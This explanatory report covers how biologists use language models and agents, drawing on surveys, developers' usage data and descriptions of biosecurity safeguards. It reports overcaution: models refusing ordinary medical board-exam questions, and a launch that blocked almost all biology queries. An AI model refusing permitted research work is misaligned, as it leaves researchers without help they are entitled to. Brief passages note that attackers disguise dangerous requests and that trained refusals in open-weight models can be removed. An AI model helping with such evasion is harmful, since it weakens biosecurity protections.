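# How life scientists use AI and what legitimate research requires from it

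## What AI tools do life scientists use, and what are the safeguards on them?

Biologists, chemists and clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to search and summarise papers, plan experiments, write analysis code, predict the shapes of proteins and design new molecules. Some of these programs are general, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while others do a single scientific job. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

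A small part of the work these tools speed up would also help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that run the most capable systems therefore restrict what those systems will do in biology and chemistry, and the restrictions sometimes affect ordinary research too.

### The tools

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes prose or code. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running code and using other software. If a biologist wants to know whether two sets of measurements differ, a language model explains which statistical test to use, while an agent opens the data file, runs the test, corrects its code if the first attempt fails, and returns a number and a plot. The model used in an agent needs no special training in biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper that introduces a set of biosecurity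 tests for agents, reports that general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, perform strongly on biological research tasks once they have suitable tools.

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, DNA or other molecules. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Many of these tools are awkward to use. Users often have to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. An AI agent can do much of this work, so a researcher may type a question in plain language and never see the design tool that produced the answer.

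Chemists use retrosynthesis software to find ways to make a molecule. The software works backwards, dividing the target into simpler molecules that could form it through a known type of reaction, then dividing those in turn until every piece is available from a supplier. It produces a list of candidate routes. Language models now attempt the same task, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model specialised in the life sciences, includes retrosynthesis among the skills the company tested.

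### One project from start to finish

A student might want to know how much antibiotic resistance leaves a hospital through its drains. Particular genes often allow bacteria to survive an antibiotic, so the student would measure which of these genes are in the wastewater and how common they are.

The student starts by reading earlier surveys to learn which genes they counted and how they took samples. An agent with access to literature databases can search for, sort and summarise the papers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a free add-on for Codex, the company's coding agent, that connects OpenAI's models to more than 50 databases and tools and includes a workflow for literature review.

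A language model alone is enough for planning. The student can describe the building and the budget and ask how many drains to sample, on how many days, and which controls would reveal contamination. The model can also draft a protocol (the written steps of a laboratory procedure) for a supervisor to correct.

The student then works with physical samples in the wet lab, filtering the wastewater and extracting DNA from what stays on the filter. A language model cannot do this work, but it can help when something goes wrong. For example, substances in wastewater can interfere with the enzymes that later steps depend on. If the samples give no result, the student can describe what happened and ask the model for likely causes.

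The sequencing machine turns the DNA into a file of many short stretches of sequence. Someone then has to check the file's quality and run it through a chain of programs, usually on a shared cluster. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announces an agent for such jobs. It drafts a plan, asks before it accesses new computing resources, and submits the job to the laboratory's existing machines.

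In the analysis, the student compares the sequences with databases of known resistance genes, and the same agent can run the comparison and the statistics. If a gene resembles a known one but differs in several places, structure prediction can show whether the differences lie near the part of the protein that acts on the antibiotic. Claude Science connects to two tools that do this, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, and the Codex add-on connects to AlphaFold, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports.

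Writing is the last stage. Agents can draft text and make figures, and Claude Science attaches the code that produced each figure. A second agent checks citations and calculations. The student still has to read the draft closely, since the reviewing agent may well miss the same mistakes that the writing agent missed.

This project doesn't need retrosynthesis software. A chemist would use it if they wanted to make a new compound that blocks the resistance protein the student found.

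### Dual use

Knowledge or a capability is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both projects would look suspicious to someone who saw only the laboratory steps.

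Developers of language models are in much the same position, because a request seldom reveals its purpose. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent that saves a student from having to learn a difficult design tool can do the same for someone who intends harm. This is one of the Frontier Model Forum's main concerns.

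The wastewater survey poses little risk, since the student only counts genes already in the water. The chemist's project is just as legitimate but closer to research that could be misused, because molecular design is one of the areas, along with virology and toxicology, that Anthropic treats as dual use.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving help its developer considers dangerous. Safeguards are separate from the system's ability. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is open to the public, but Mythos is open only to users Anthropic has approved. When a company runs a model on its own computers, safeguards can act in four places.

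One safeguard is the model itself, which the developer can train to decline requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that, for the general public, the model refuses explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects, it gives high-level information but withholds step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting for the wet lab. Users may not notice this second restriction because they still get an answer, though a vaguer one. A developer can also relax this training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. That model is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but it still refuses requests that would meaningfully help with weapons. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use it, rather than on broad refusals and real-time blocking.

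The next safeguard applies to the request. The developer screens it with a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers in a restricted category. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, flagged requests never reached the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article on attempts to test it. The classifiers check files, web search results and stored memory as well as what the user types, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A student who attaches a folder of papers on dangerous bacteria might therefore trigger a block while asking for help with a bibliography.

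A classifier can also screen the answer, which helps when a request looks harmless and only the reply reveals the risk. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes a two-step system. A fast classifier picks out conversations on restricted subjects, then a slower model identifies which category of threat, if any, the answer belongs to and blocks it if the risk is high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that judges the answer together with the request. A classifier that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, about one case in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Because that traffic covers all subjects, the figure is a poor guide to how often a microbiologist's exchanges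 are flagged.

A system can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to an older model, Opus 5. The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus 5 until the user changes it back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5.5, and the arrangement also applies inside Claude Science. People who connect their own software to the models have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. How much a fallback affects a researcher depends on the difference between the two models on the task, which may be nothing for a summary and large for a long analysis.

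These arrangements depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, and users can weaken those with further training.

### False positives and false negatives

A safeguard produces a false positive when it stops a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports clear false positives, in which the model refused anatomy and physiology questions like those on medical students' board exams. The paper does not identify which safeguard was responsible, because an outside tester could not tell.

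For any given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error, letting harmful requests through or refusing benign ones, only by accepting more of the other. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra with requests the system should refuse and requests it should answer. OpenAI reports that the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 17.1% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of benign requests that were refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. The test counted both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals.

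Because harmful requests are rare, a false positive rate of 4.7% can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If, for illustration, 100 out of 100,000 biology requests were harmful, safeguards with Astra's rates would block 83 of them, along with about 4,700 harmless requests. About 98% of the blocked requests would then come from people doing nothing wrong. The real proportion could be lower, since everyday questions may trigger the safeguards less often than SecureBio's test requests did.

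Developers and researchers do not always mean the same thing by a false positive. Anthropic counts one when a classifier flags content outside the scope the company set for it, and that scope includes dual-use biology. If a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus goes to a weaker model, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, but the researcher still loses the better answer. Anthropic did accept many false positives by its own definition when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and it has since narrowed the classifier.

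### Five kinds of evidence

Surveys can show what researchers across a profession say they use and what puts them off, but not whether a tool improved their work. Who conducts a survey also matters. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide*, which promotes one of the company's products, cites company interviews in which 91% of scientists wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier.

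Usage records are a developer's own data on what users ask its systems. They show how people use one company's product, but not whether the answers were right or what users did with them. Developers normally publish only totals, which outsiders cannot check.

Publication data, such as the number of papers that cite a tool, can show how its use spreads across fields and over time. But these data miss use that researchers don't acknowledge, and they cannot separate the tool's effect from the talents of the people who adopt it.

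Developers and others score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks can compare models on equal terms, but they cannot show that a scientist who uses a model will get a better result. One benchmark in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 consists of 52 laboratory protocols, each with three questions about an error that an expert has introduced, so a good score means that the model gives good written advice. Scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI notes that tests with open-ended answers can reward length, and it adjusts its health scores accordingly. Several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards led it to refuse some of their questions or pass them to a weaker model. OpenAI switched its biology filters off for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, so those scores describe a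 more permissive system than ordinary users have.

Randomized trials assign people by chance to work with or without AI. They can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources alone, but only for the people, tasks and models in the trial. A trial in a real laboratory takes months, and by the time the results are available, the developer has often replaced the model tested. Trials that bear on weapons also have to use harmless stand-in tasks, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to do anything dangerous. OpenAI mentions this approach in its plans for laboratory studies with novices. How well success at the stand-in task predicts success at the real one is a matter of judgement.

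## How many biologists use language models, for what, and what holds them back?

Most biologists who answer surveys now say they use AI in their research, mainly to find and understand papers, edit text and write code. The share across the profession is uncertain because surveys of biologists tend to be small or out of date, and the largest recent ones mix biologists with researchers from other fields. People who hold back often mention errors in the answers, and those who work for companies also worry about confidential data.

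### The main surveys

The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) summarises a survey that the society, a professional body, launched in March 2026. Of the 63 respondents, 79% said they currently use AI in their research. The summary refers to "AI" in general, so that figure might include microbiologists who used only AlphaFold. The summary does not explain how the society recruited respondents. The society publishes journals, but it has no obvious stake in a high figure.

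A much larger survey by Ithaka S+R, a non-profit that studies higher education, is now mainly of historical interest. In February and March 2024 it emailed academics at US universities and colleges, including about 24,000 in biomedical fields, and 770 biomedical researchers responded. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that funds biomedical research, supported the work. Ithaka S+R asked about generative AI, which it defined as models that create original content such as text, images or code. It found that 63% of the biomedical researchers had used generative AI in their research but 60% were not using it at the time, so more than a third of those who had tried it had stopped. Only 7% used it regularly.

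Benchling's *2026 Biotech AI Report* uses a November 2025 survey of about 100 biotechnology and pharmaceutical organisations in the United States and Europe. An outside research firm ran the survey, but Benchling sells laboratory software to organisations like these. Every organisation in the sample already used AI, so the results can't show how many companies have adopted it. Of those surveyed, 76% used AI for literature review, 71% for protein structure prediction, 66% for scientific reporting and 58% for identifying drug targets.

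*Nature* polled 1,907 scientists from many fields in June 2026. *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports their attitudes but not how many of them use AI. Almost 48% felt negative about AI, and 63% thought the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits. Almost 60% nevertheless believed they would fall behind without AI, so some of the users counted in other surveys may be using it reluctantly.

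### The margin of error on the 79% figure

Suppose the Microbiology Society had chosen its 63 respondents at random from all microbiologists. Chance would still make the result imprecise. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how much it varies from one random sample to another, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is the share who said yes and n is the number of respondents:

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 63) ≈ 0.051

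The standard error is about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points either way, which gives a range of 69% to 89%. Halving the margin would take four times as many respondents.

This calculation leaves out self-selection. Microbiologists who use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If they were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, a true share of 65% would produce a result of 79%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 56%. The bias could also run the other way, because people who dislike AI may be keen to say so. If non-users were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 88%.

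Collecting more responses reduces random error but not this bias. For example, Ithaka S+R reports a margin of error of 3 points for its biomedical sample, but about 97% of the biomedical researchers it contacted did not complete the survey. Nobody knows how their use of AI compared with respondents' use.

*Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities* (Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of academic scientists had used generative AI in teaching or research, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. In late 2023, the researchers invited 777 randomly chosen members of a survey panel, received 232 usable responses and weighted them by gender, field and rank. The panel was recruited from about 18,500 academics at randomly selected research universities, and its members had joined to give opinions on many topics, which reduced the influence of interest in AI on who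 took part. However, only 7.5% of the academics approached had joined the panel, and only 16 of the 232 respondents were biologists. A figure of 65% from 16 people would have a margin of error of about 23 points.

### Why adoption figures differ so much

Published estimates of the share of researchers who use AI range from less than 10% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the surveys counted as use.

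Estimates of adoption depend heavily on whether occasional users count. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports a June 2024 survey of two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, which invited all their staff to take part. Of the 6,215 researchers who completed it, 25.9% used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them for work. Adoption in this sample was therefore about 26% counting only daily users and 78% counting all users.

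The share of researchers who use AI also depends on the purpose. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025 and found that 84% used AI tools in some way, but only 62% used them for research and publication tasks, according to Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Another publisher, Elsevier, found that 58% of 3,200 researchers used AI tools that year, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*.

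Survey results also depend on which kind of AI the question asks about. Someone who uses a program that classifies microscope images may leave it out when asked about generative AI but include it when asked about "AI tools". The year of the survey matters too, because habits have changed quickly. Wiley's figure for overall use rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google, found that nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day. A 2026 survey by Research Solutions, a company that sells research software, put the figure at 58%, but its more than 400 respondents included people in consulting and technology companies (Library Learning Space, 2026).

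| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counted as use | Share | Does the sponsor sell to researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaka S+R | Early 2024 | 770 US biomedical researchers | Generative AI in research, ever | 63% | No AI tools; a philanthropy supported it |
| Ithaka S+R | Early 2024 | The same people | Generative AI in research, regularly | 7% | As above |
| Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | June 2024 | 6,215 researchers in Germany, all fields | AI tools for work, at least daily | 25.9% | No |
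| Wiley, reported by Digital Scholarship | 2025 | More than 2,400 researchers, all fields | AI for research and publication tasks | 62% | Yes, publishing |
| Microbiology Society | March 2026 | 63 respondents | AI in research, currently | 79% | Journals |
| Google, in Codreanu and colleagues | 2026 | More than 600 scientists | Any AI, every day | Nearly half | Yes, AI |
| Research Solutions, reported by Library Learning Space | 2026 | More than 400 staff, universities and companies | AI tools, at least daily | 58% | Yes, research software |

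Acknowledgements in papers are a weak check on what people say in surveys. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model. That is far below the share of biologists who say they use AI. Some of the gap is legitimate, since authors rarely mention how they found or read a paper, but some is probably non-disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) describes an Oxford University Press survey in which nearly half of journal authors did not fully acknowledge their AI use.

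### What biologists use it for

Ithaka S+R's 2024 survey of biomedical researchers gives the most detailed ranking of uses because it asked about 15 separate tasks, though its percentages are now too low. Writing was the most common use, with 31% using generative AI to check or improve grammar. Working with the literature came next, as 25% had used it to extract knowledge from papers and 16% to find relevant ones. About 16% used it at least sometimes to write code. Data analysis was less common. Only 7% had used it to generate hypotheses and 6% to design experiments, which was the survey's closest item to writing a protocol.

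Only 5% of the researchers had tried automated manuscript writing, and 10% had used AI to draft a grant proposal. Most who had used AI for either task rated the results fair or poor, whereas about three-quarters of those who had used it for grammar rated the results good or very good.

Working with literature and writing were also among the most common uses in later surveys. In the Microbiology Society's survey, 51% used AI as a "reader" of scientific papers, for example to find or understand them, and 49% used it as an "author", for tasks such as language editing and managing references. Only 10% used it to review papers. Respondents also mentioned data analysis, coding and developing ideas, but the society gives no percentages for these. In Elsevier's survey, 61% used AI mainly to find recent research, 51% to collect and summarise literature and 41% to prepare grant applications. OpenAI's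 records of scientists' messages, covered in the next section, show a similar emphasis on reading and writing.

Using chatbots to work on ideas may be more common than Ithaka S+R's ranking suggests. The German survey, only three months later, found that testing ideas was among the most common uses, along with writing code and drafting papers. Both results can be right, because a researcher may ask a chatbot to criticise an idea without asking it for a hypothesis.

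There is little good evidence on biologists' use of language models for protocols. Surveys provide the most information about editing and literature searches, where there is usually less reason for safeguards to block help. The gap matters for safeguards because OpenAI's public models withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions and troubleshooting on dual-use subjects.

### Academia and industry, juniors and seniors

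No survey here used the same questions with comparable samples of academic and company biologists. The clearest difference between the two groups is in the tools they use. In Benchling's sample, structure prediction was almost as common as literature review. In Ithaka S+R's survey, only 14% of the biomedical researchers who had used generative AI had tried a tool designed for biomedicine, while nearly 80% had used general ones. Differences between the surveys explain part of this gap. Benchling counted organisations, and a company may count as an adopter when only one of its teams uses a tool. Its survey was also done more than a year later and included specialised models that some academics might not think of as generative AI.

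Even Benchling's adopters used AI less for generative design (creating new molecules) and for predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Benchling attributes this to scattered, incomplete data that are hard to validate.

The evidence on career stage is better, and junior researchers use AI more. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), a press release from the publisher Springer Nature, reports on a March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries. About 48% of those with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. Springer Nature sells journals and is developing AI products for researchers, but that commercial interest does not obviously explain a difference between junior and senior researchers.

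*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in programming. It surveyed 868 scientists who write code, including 264 life scientists, in July and August 2025. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and online groups, mostly in the United States, and offered a prize draw. Student research assistants used generative AI most often. People with less programming experience also used it more, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

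Surveys of professors tend to underestimate how much laboratories use language models, because students and postdocs do much of the daily work at the bench and on the computer. Ithaka S+R's respondents, for example, had a median of 20 years' experience.

Junior researchers also seem likely to work with public versions of the tools. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that Springer Nature's respondents mentioned, and only 11% of respondents had institutional funding for their main tool. Most used free tools or paid for them personally. A student who does either gets the public version's safeguards, even if the developer would approve the student's university for a less restricted model.

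### What holds researchers back

Inaccurate output tops most lists of barriers. In Ithaka S+R's survey, 74% of researchers called inaccurate or unreliable output a moderate or large barrier, and biomedical researchers were more concerned than average. *The state of artificial intelligence in medical research*, an earlier survey of 226 authors from leading medical journals, found that 84% saw content errors as a key challenge, compared with 66% for ethical questions, 36% for privacy and 9% for cost. BioInformatics' *2026 Perceptions of AI Survey Insights Beyond the Bench* (2026) describes trust in AI output as a persistent barrier for most of the 443 life science researchers it surveyed. BioInformatics, a market research business, sells the full results to companies that supply those researchers.

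Scientists lose time to inaccuracy even when the final result is right, because someone has to check it. Anthropic (2025) used its own model, Claude, to interview 125 scientists recruited through platforms for paid online work, and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier. A mathematician in the group said that checking the output took as long as the work it replaced. For *Science at the Frontier*, a study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. About 45% spent time checking or correcting answers, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study (许, 2026). The complaint is therefore common even among willing users.

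Many researchers also don't know how to use the tools well or what their institutions allow. Ithaka S+R found that 47% of biomedical researchers considered uncertainty about good practice for research integrity a major barrier, and another 24% a moderate one. In an earlier Wiley survey (summarised in infoDOCKET, 2025), more than 60% of researchers cited a lack of guidelines and training, and life scientists were the most cautious group. The microbiologists who wanted to use AI more named subscription costs, lack of training and compliance with institutional guidelines as obstacles.

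The German survey tested researchers' prompting skill by showing them a picture of a visual phenomenon and asking them to write a prompt that would lead a language model to identify it. Only 21% succeeded, and those with training did much better than those without. When asked for their top two reasons for limited use, researchers chose legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and lack of suitable tools (16.6%) almost equally often.

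Confidentiality is a bigger concern in industry. A medical scientist at a commercial organisation told Anthropic's interviewer that their employer did not trust AI systems enough to share its data with them. Employers have acted on this concern. *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools* (Buntz, 2026) cites an early 2024 survey in which 65% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies had banned staff from using ChatGPT. Companies have since become more open to such tools, and Pfizer, for example, built its own version.

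Restrictions at work do not necessarily stop people using AI. Sapio Sciences, which sells electronic laboratory notebooks, surveyed 150 scientists in drug research, contract laboratories, diagnostics and pharmaceutical manufacturing. Of these, 45% used public AI tools for work through personal accounts. Sapio has an interest in this result because it sells an approved alternative, but Buntz notes that the security company Netskope found a similar figure, 47%, among users of generative AI in businesses generally. In Sapio's survey, 81% also said they would trust an AI suggestion only if they could review the evidence behind it.

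People who avoid AI give a wider range of reasons. O'Brien and colleagues asked scientists who did not regularly use generative AI for programming why they didn't, and 210 answered in their own words. The most common reasons were concern about losing or never developing skills and ethical objections, with 45 responses each. The most common ethical objection concerned the environment. Forty-two respondents had no need for the tools, 41 found that they saved no time, 40 mentioned accuracy and only 10 mentioned privacy. Accuracy may rank lower here partly because respondents had no list to choose from, and partly because programmers can often test whether code works.

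### Refusals

None of these surveys reports how often an AI system refused a researcher's request. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who asked an open-ended question that people could have answered by complaining about refusals. They sorted the 210 answers into 15 categories, none of which covers refusals. But they asked only people who had never tried the tools or did not use them regularly, so they would have missed a virologist who met a refusal every week and kept using the model. The question also concerned programming, which seldom requires the laboratory detail that developers restrict.

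Some complaints about quality may actually be about refusals. A researcher who gets a vague answer about a virus, or whose question goes to a weaker model, may conclude that AI is unreliable. The older surveys, by Ithaka S+R and by O'Brien and colleagues, also finished collecting answers before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The absence of refusals from these results is therefore weak evidence that refusals are rare. A better survey would ask biologists how many of their requests an AI system had refused or passed to another model in the past month, what the requests were about, and whether they found the answer elsewhere.

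## What do AI developers' own records show about scientific use?

Developers' records show that scientists use language models heavily, but they contain little detail about biology. In January 2026, OpenAI counted about 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics. Anthropic publishes the mix of tasks people bring to its Claude models, but it groups them by occupation, which makes much of what biologists do hard to see. Neither set of figures shows how many biology requests fall in the areas that safeguards restrict.

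### How to study conversations without reading them

A developer holds millions of conversations, many containing private or commercial details. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to study them in bulk with its own models. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

The system starts with a random sample of conversations. A model reads each one and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wants done. The model is instructed to leave out private information. For the student surveying hospital wastewater, the answer might be "find out why a DNA extraction failed". Ordinary software can record simpler properties, such as the number of messages.

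The system then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a set number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The student's request might end up in a group with several hundred others about failed extractions.

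The system then drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes any description that still contains private information. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at scientific research and work down to a topic such as cancer immunology. The analyst sees titles, descriptions and counts.

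Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because the models were evasive about such material. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the system's accuracy on restricted biology. In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, but none of the final descriptions did. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in a 2026 data release and failed.

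Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for enforcing its rules, and staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of authorised staff have access. Tamkin and colleagues add that this version has no minimum group size and that a few designated staff may read flagged conversations.

### OpenAI's count of advanced science messages

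OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) uses a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from January to December 2025. It counts a message as "advanced" if it is oriented toward research and needs graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently. Over the year, the weekly number of these messages rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million, an increase of about 47%. By January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were sending them. The average per user was therefore:

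8.4 million / 1.3 million ≈ 6.5 messages a week

That is a little more than one each working day, though a few heavy users may account for much of it. People in this group also use ChatGPT for other things. OpenAI reports that they send 3.5 times as many messages as typical users and ask for an overview of a subject 9 times a week on average. Since 9 is more than 6.5, some of those requests presumably fell outside the advanced category.

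Whether a message meets the definition depends on its content, not on who sent it. A postdoc's request for clearer English in a paper may not count, because it needs no graduate-level knowledge. A master's student's question about a hard assignment may count if it reads like research.

Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports the breakdown by discipline and task. Computer science, data science and AI came first, so biology ranks below them. Writing and communication was the most common task, and analysis and calculation the least common. This broadly matches the surveys of biologists, in which writing was common and data analysis less so. Coding stands out only in comparison with typical users, as these users send nearly 12 times as many coding messages. However, the figures cover all the sciences, and a group made up most heavily of computer scientists does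 not represent biologists well. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting a large total, because in the same document it asks the US government to give researchers broad access to advanced AI systems.

OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, published in July 2026, again gives 1.3 million people and 8.4 million messages a week. OpenAI probably reused the January numbers, because six months without any change would be surprising after growth of 47% in a year.

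The July announcement does contain newer data, from 21 June to 20 July 2026, on what researchers ask for. In each field, OpenAI compared the 20% of researchers who used AI most with the rest. Nearly 7% of the heavy users' requests were for tasks that would take a person an estimated four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for the others. Researchers used ChatGPT to question ideas, learn, form hypotheses and communicate, and Codex, the coding agent, to write code and analyse results. Counting only ChatGPT messages will therefore understate how much data analysis scientists do with AI.

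### Biology in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, mainly for work. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 US occupations (Anthropic, 2026). Each task belongs to an occupation, and each occupation to a major group. The most relevant group here is "life, physical, and social science", which includes physicists and economists as well as microbiologists.

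The wastewater project shows how much biology this method can miss. A question about how many drains to sample might match a task that environmental scientists do. If the student asks Claude to repair the script that compares resistance genes, the request probably best matches "modifying software to correct errors", which counts as computing. That task was the most common in November 2025, accounting for 6% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. If the student's supervisor asks for a lecture on the results, that conversation counts as education.

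In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the science group's share of conversations was rising. In its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen between August and November 2025, both on Claude.ai and in the application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software use the model. Computing and mathematics made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records in November.

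The number of science conversations can rise even as their share of total use falls. If total use grew by half while the science share fell from 5% to 4%, there would still be 20% more science conversations. The share also depends on what other users do. In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in a week in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Changes of that size would shift the science share even if every laboratory used AI as before.

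Agents also make the counts harder to interpret. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small API calls, and each one counts as a separate task. A single genome analysis could therefore produce dozens of records, most of them labelled as programming.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic began classifying what each conversation produces, which gives a better idea of the type of work. Academic papers and theses were characteristic of coursework, although some were for work. Only 15% of the conversations that produced them were at a reading level typical of a PhD or above, so many of the "papers" in the records are probably student essays. The report also found that work conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as much text as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks. It doesn't give the reason, but short factual questions about medicines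 could explain the difference.

Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* compares each occupation's share of Claude use with its share of jobs. The ratio for life and social science technicians is 11, among the highest of any group. A high ratio can still reflect a small share of use, since an occupation with 0.2% of US jobs would reach 11 with only 2.2% of Claude use. The users may not be technicians either. Anthropic notes that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs, and a student who asks how to prepare a sample may be doing a technician's task.

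### Scientists' public code

Researchers can count users through public code, without relying on a developer's data. By default, Claude Code lists itself as a co-author of each commit, or saved change to a program. Yang (2026) used this label to identify users in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* From about 14 million profiles on ORCID, a registry of researchers, he selected 15,933 scientists who had recent peer-reviewed papers and active accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1%) had made commits with Claude Code.

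Adoption varied little between fields, ranging from about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science to 3.4% among economists and social scientists. Biology presumably falls between these. Researchers three to ten years after their first publication used the tool less than both newer and more senior colleagues. Yang estimated that about 10% of the scientists would be using it by the end of 2026 if growth continued at the same rate.

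The 2.1% is best read as a minimum because it leaves out private code, other companies' agents and anyone who turned off the co-author line. It also leaves out people who copy code from a chat window, as many biologists may do. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of any coding agent in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% had used one. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted, since a project can have many contributors and counts as using an agent if any one of them did.

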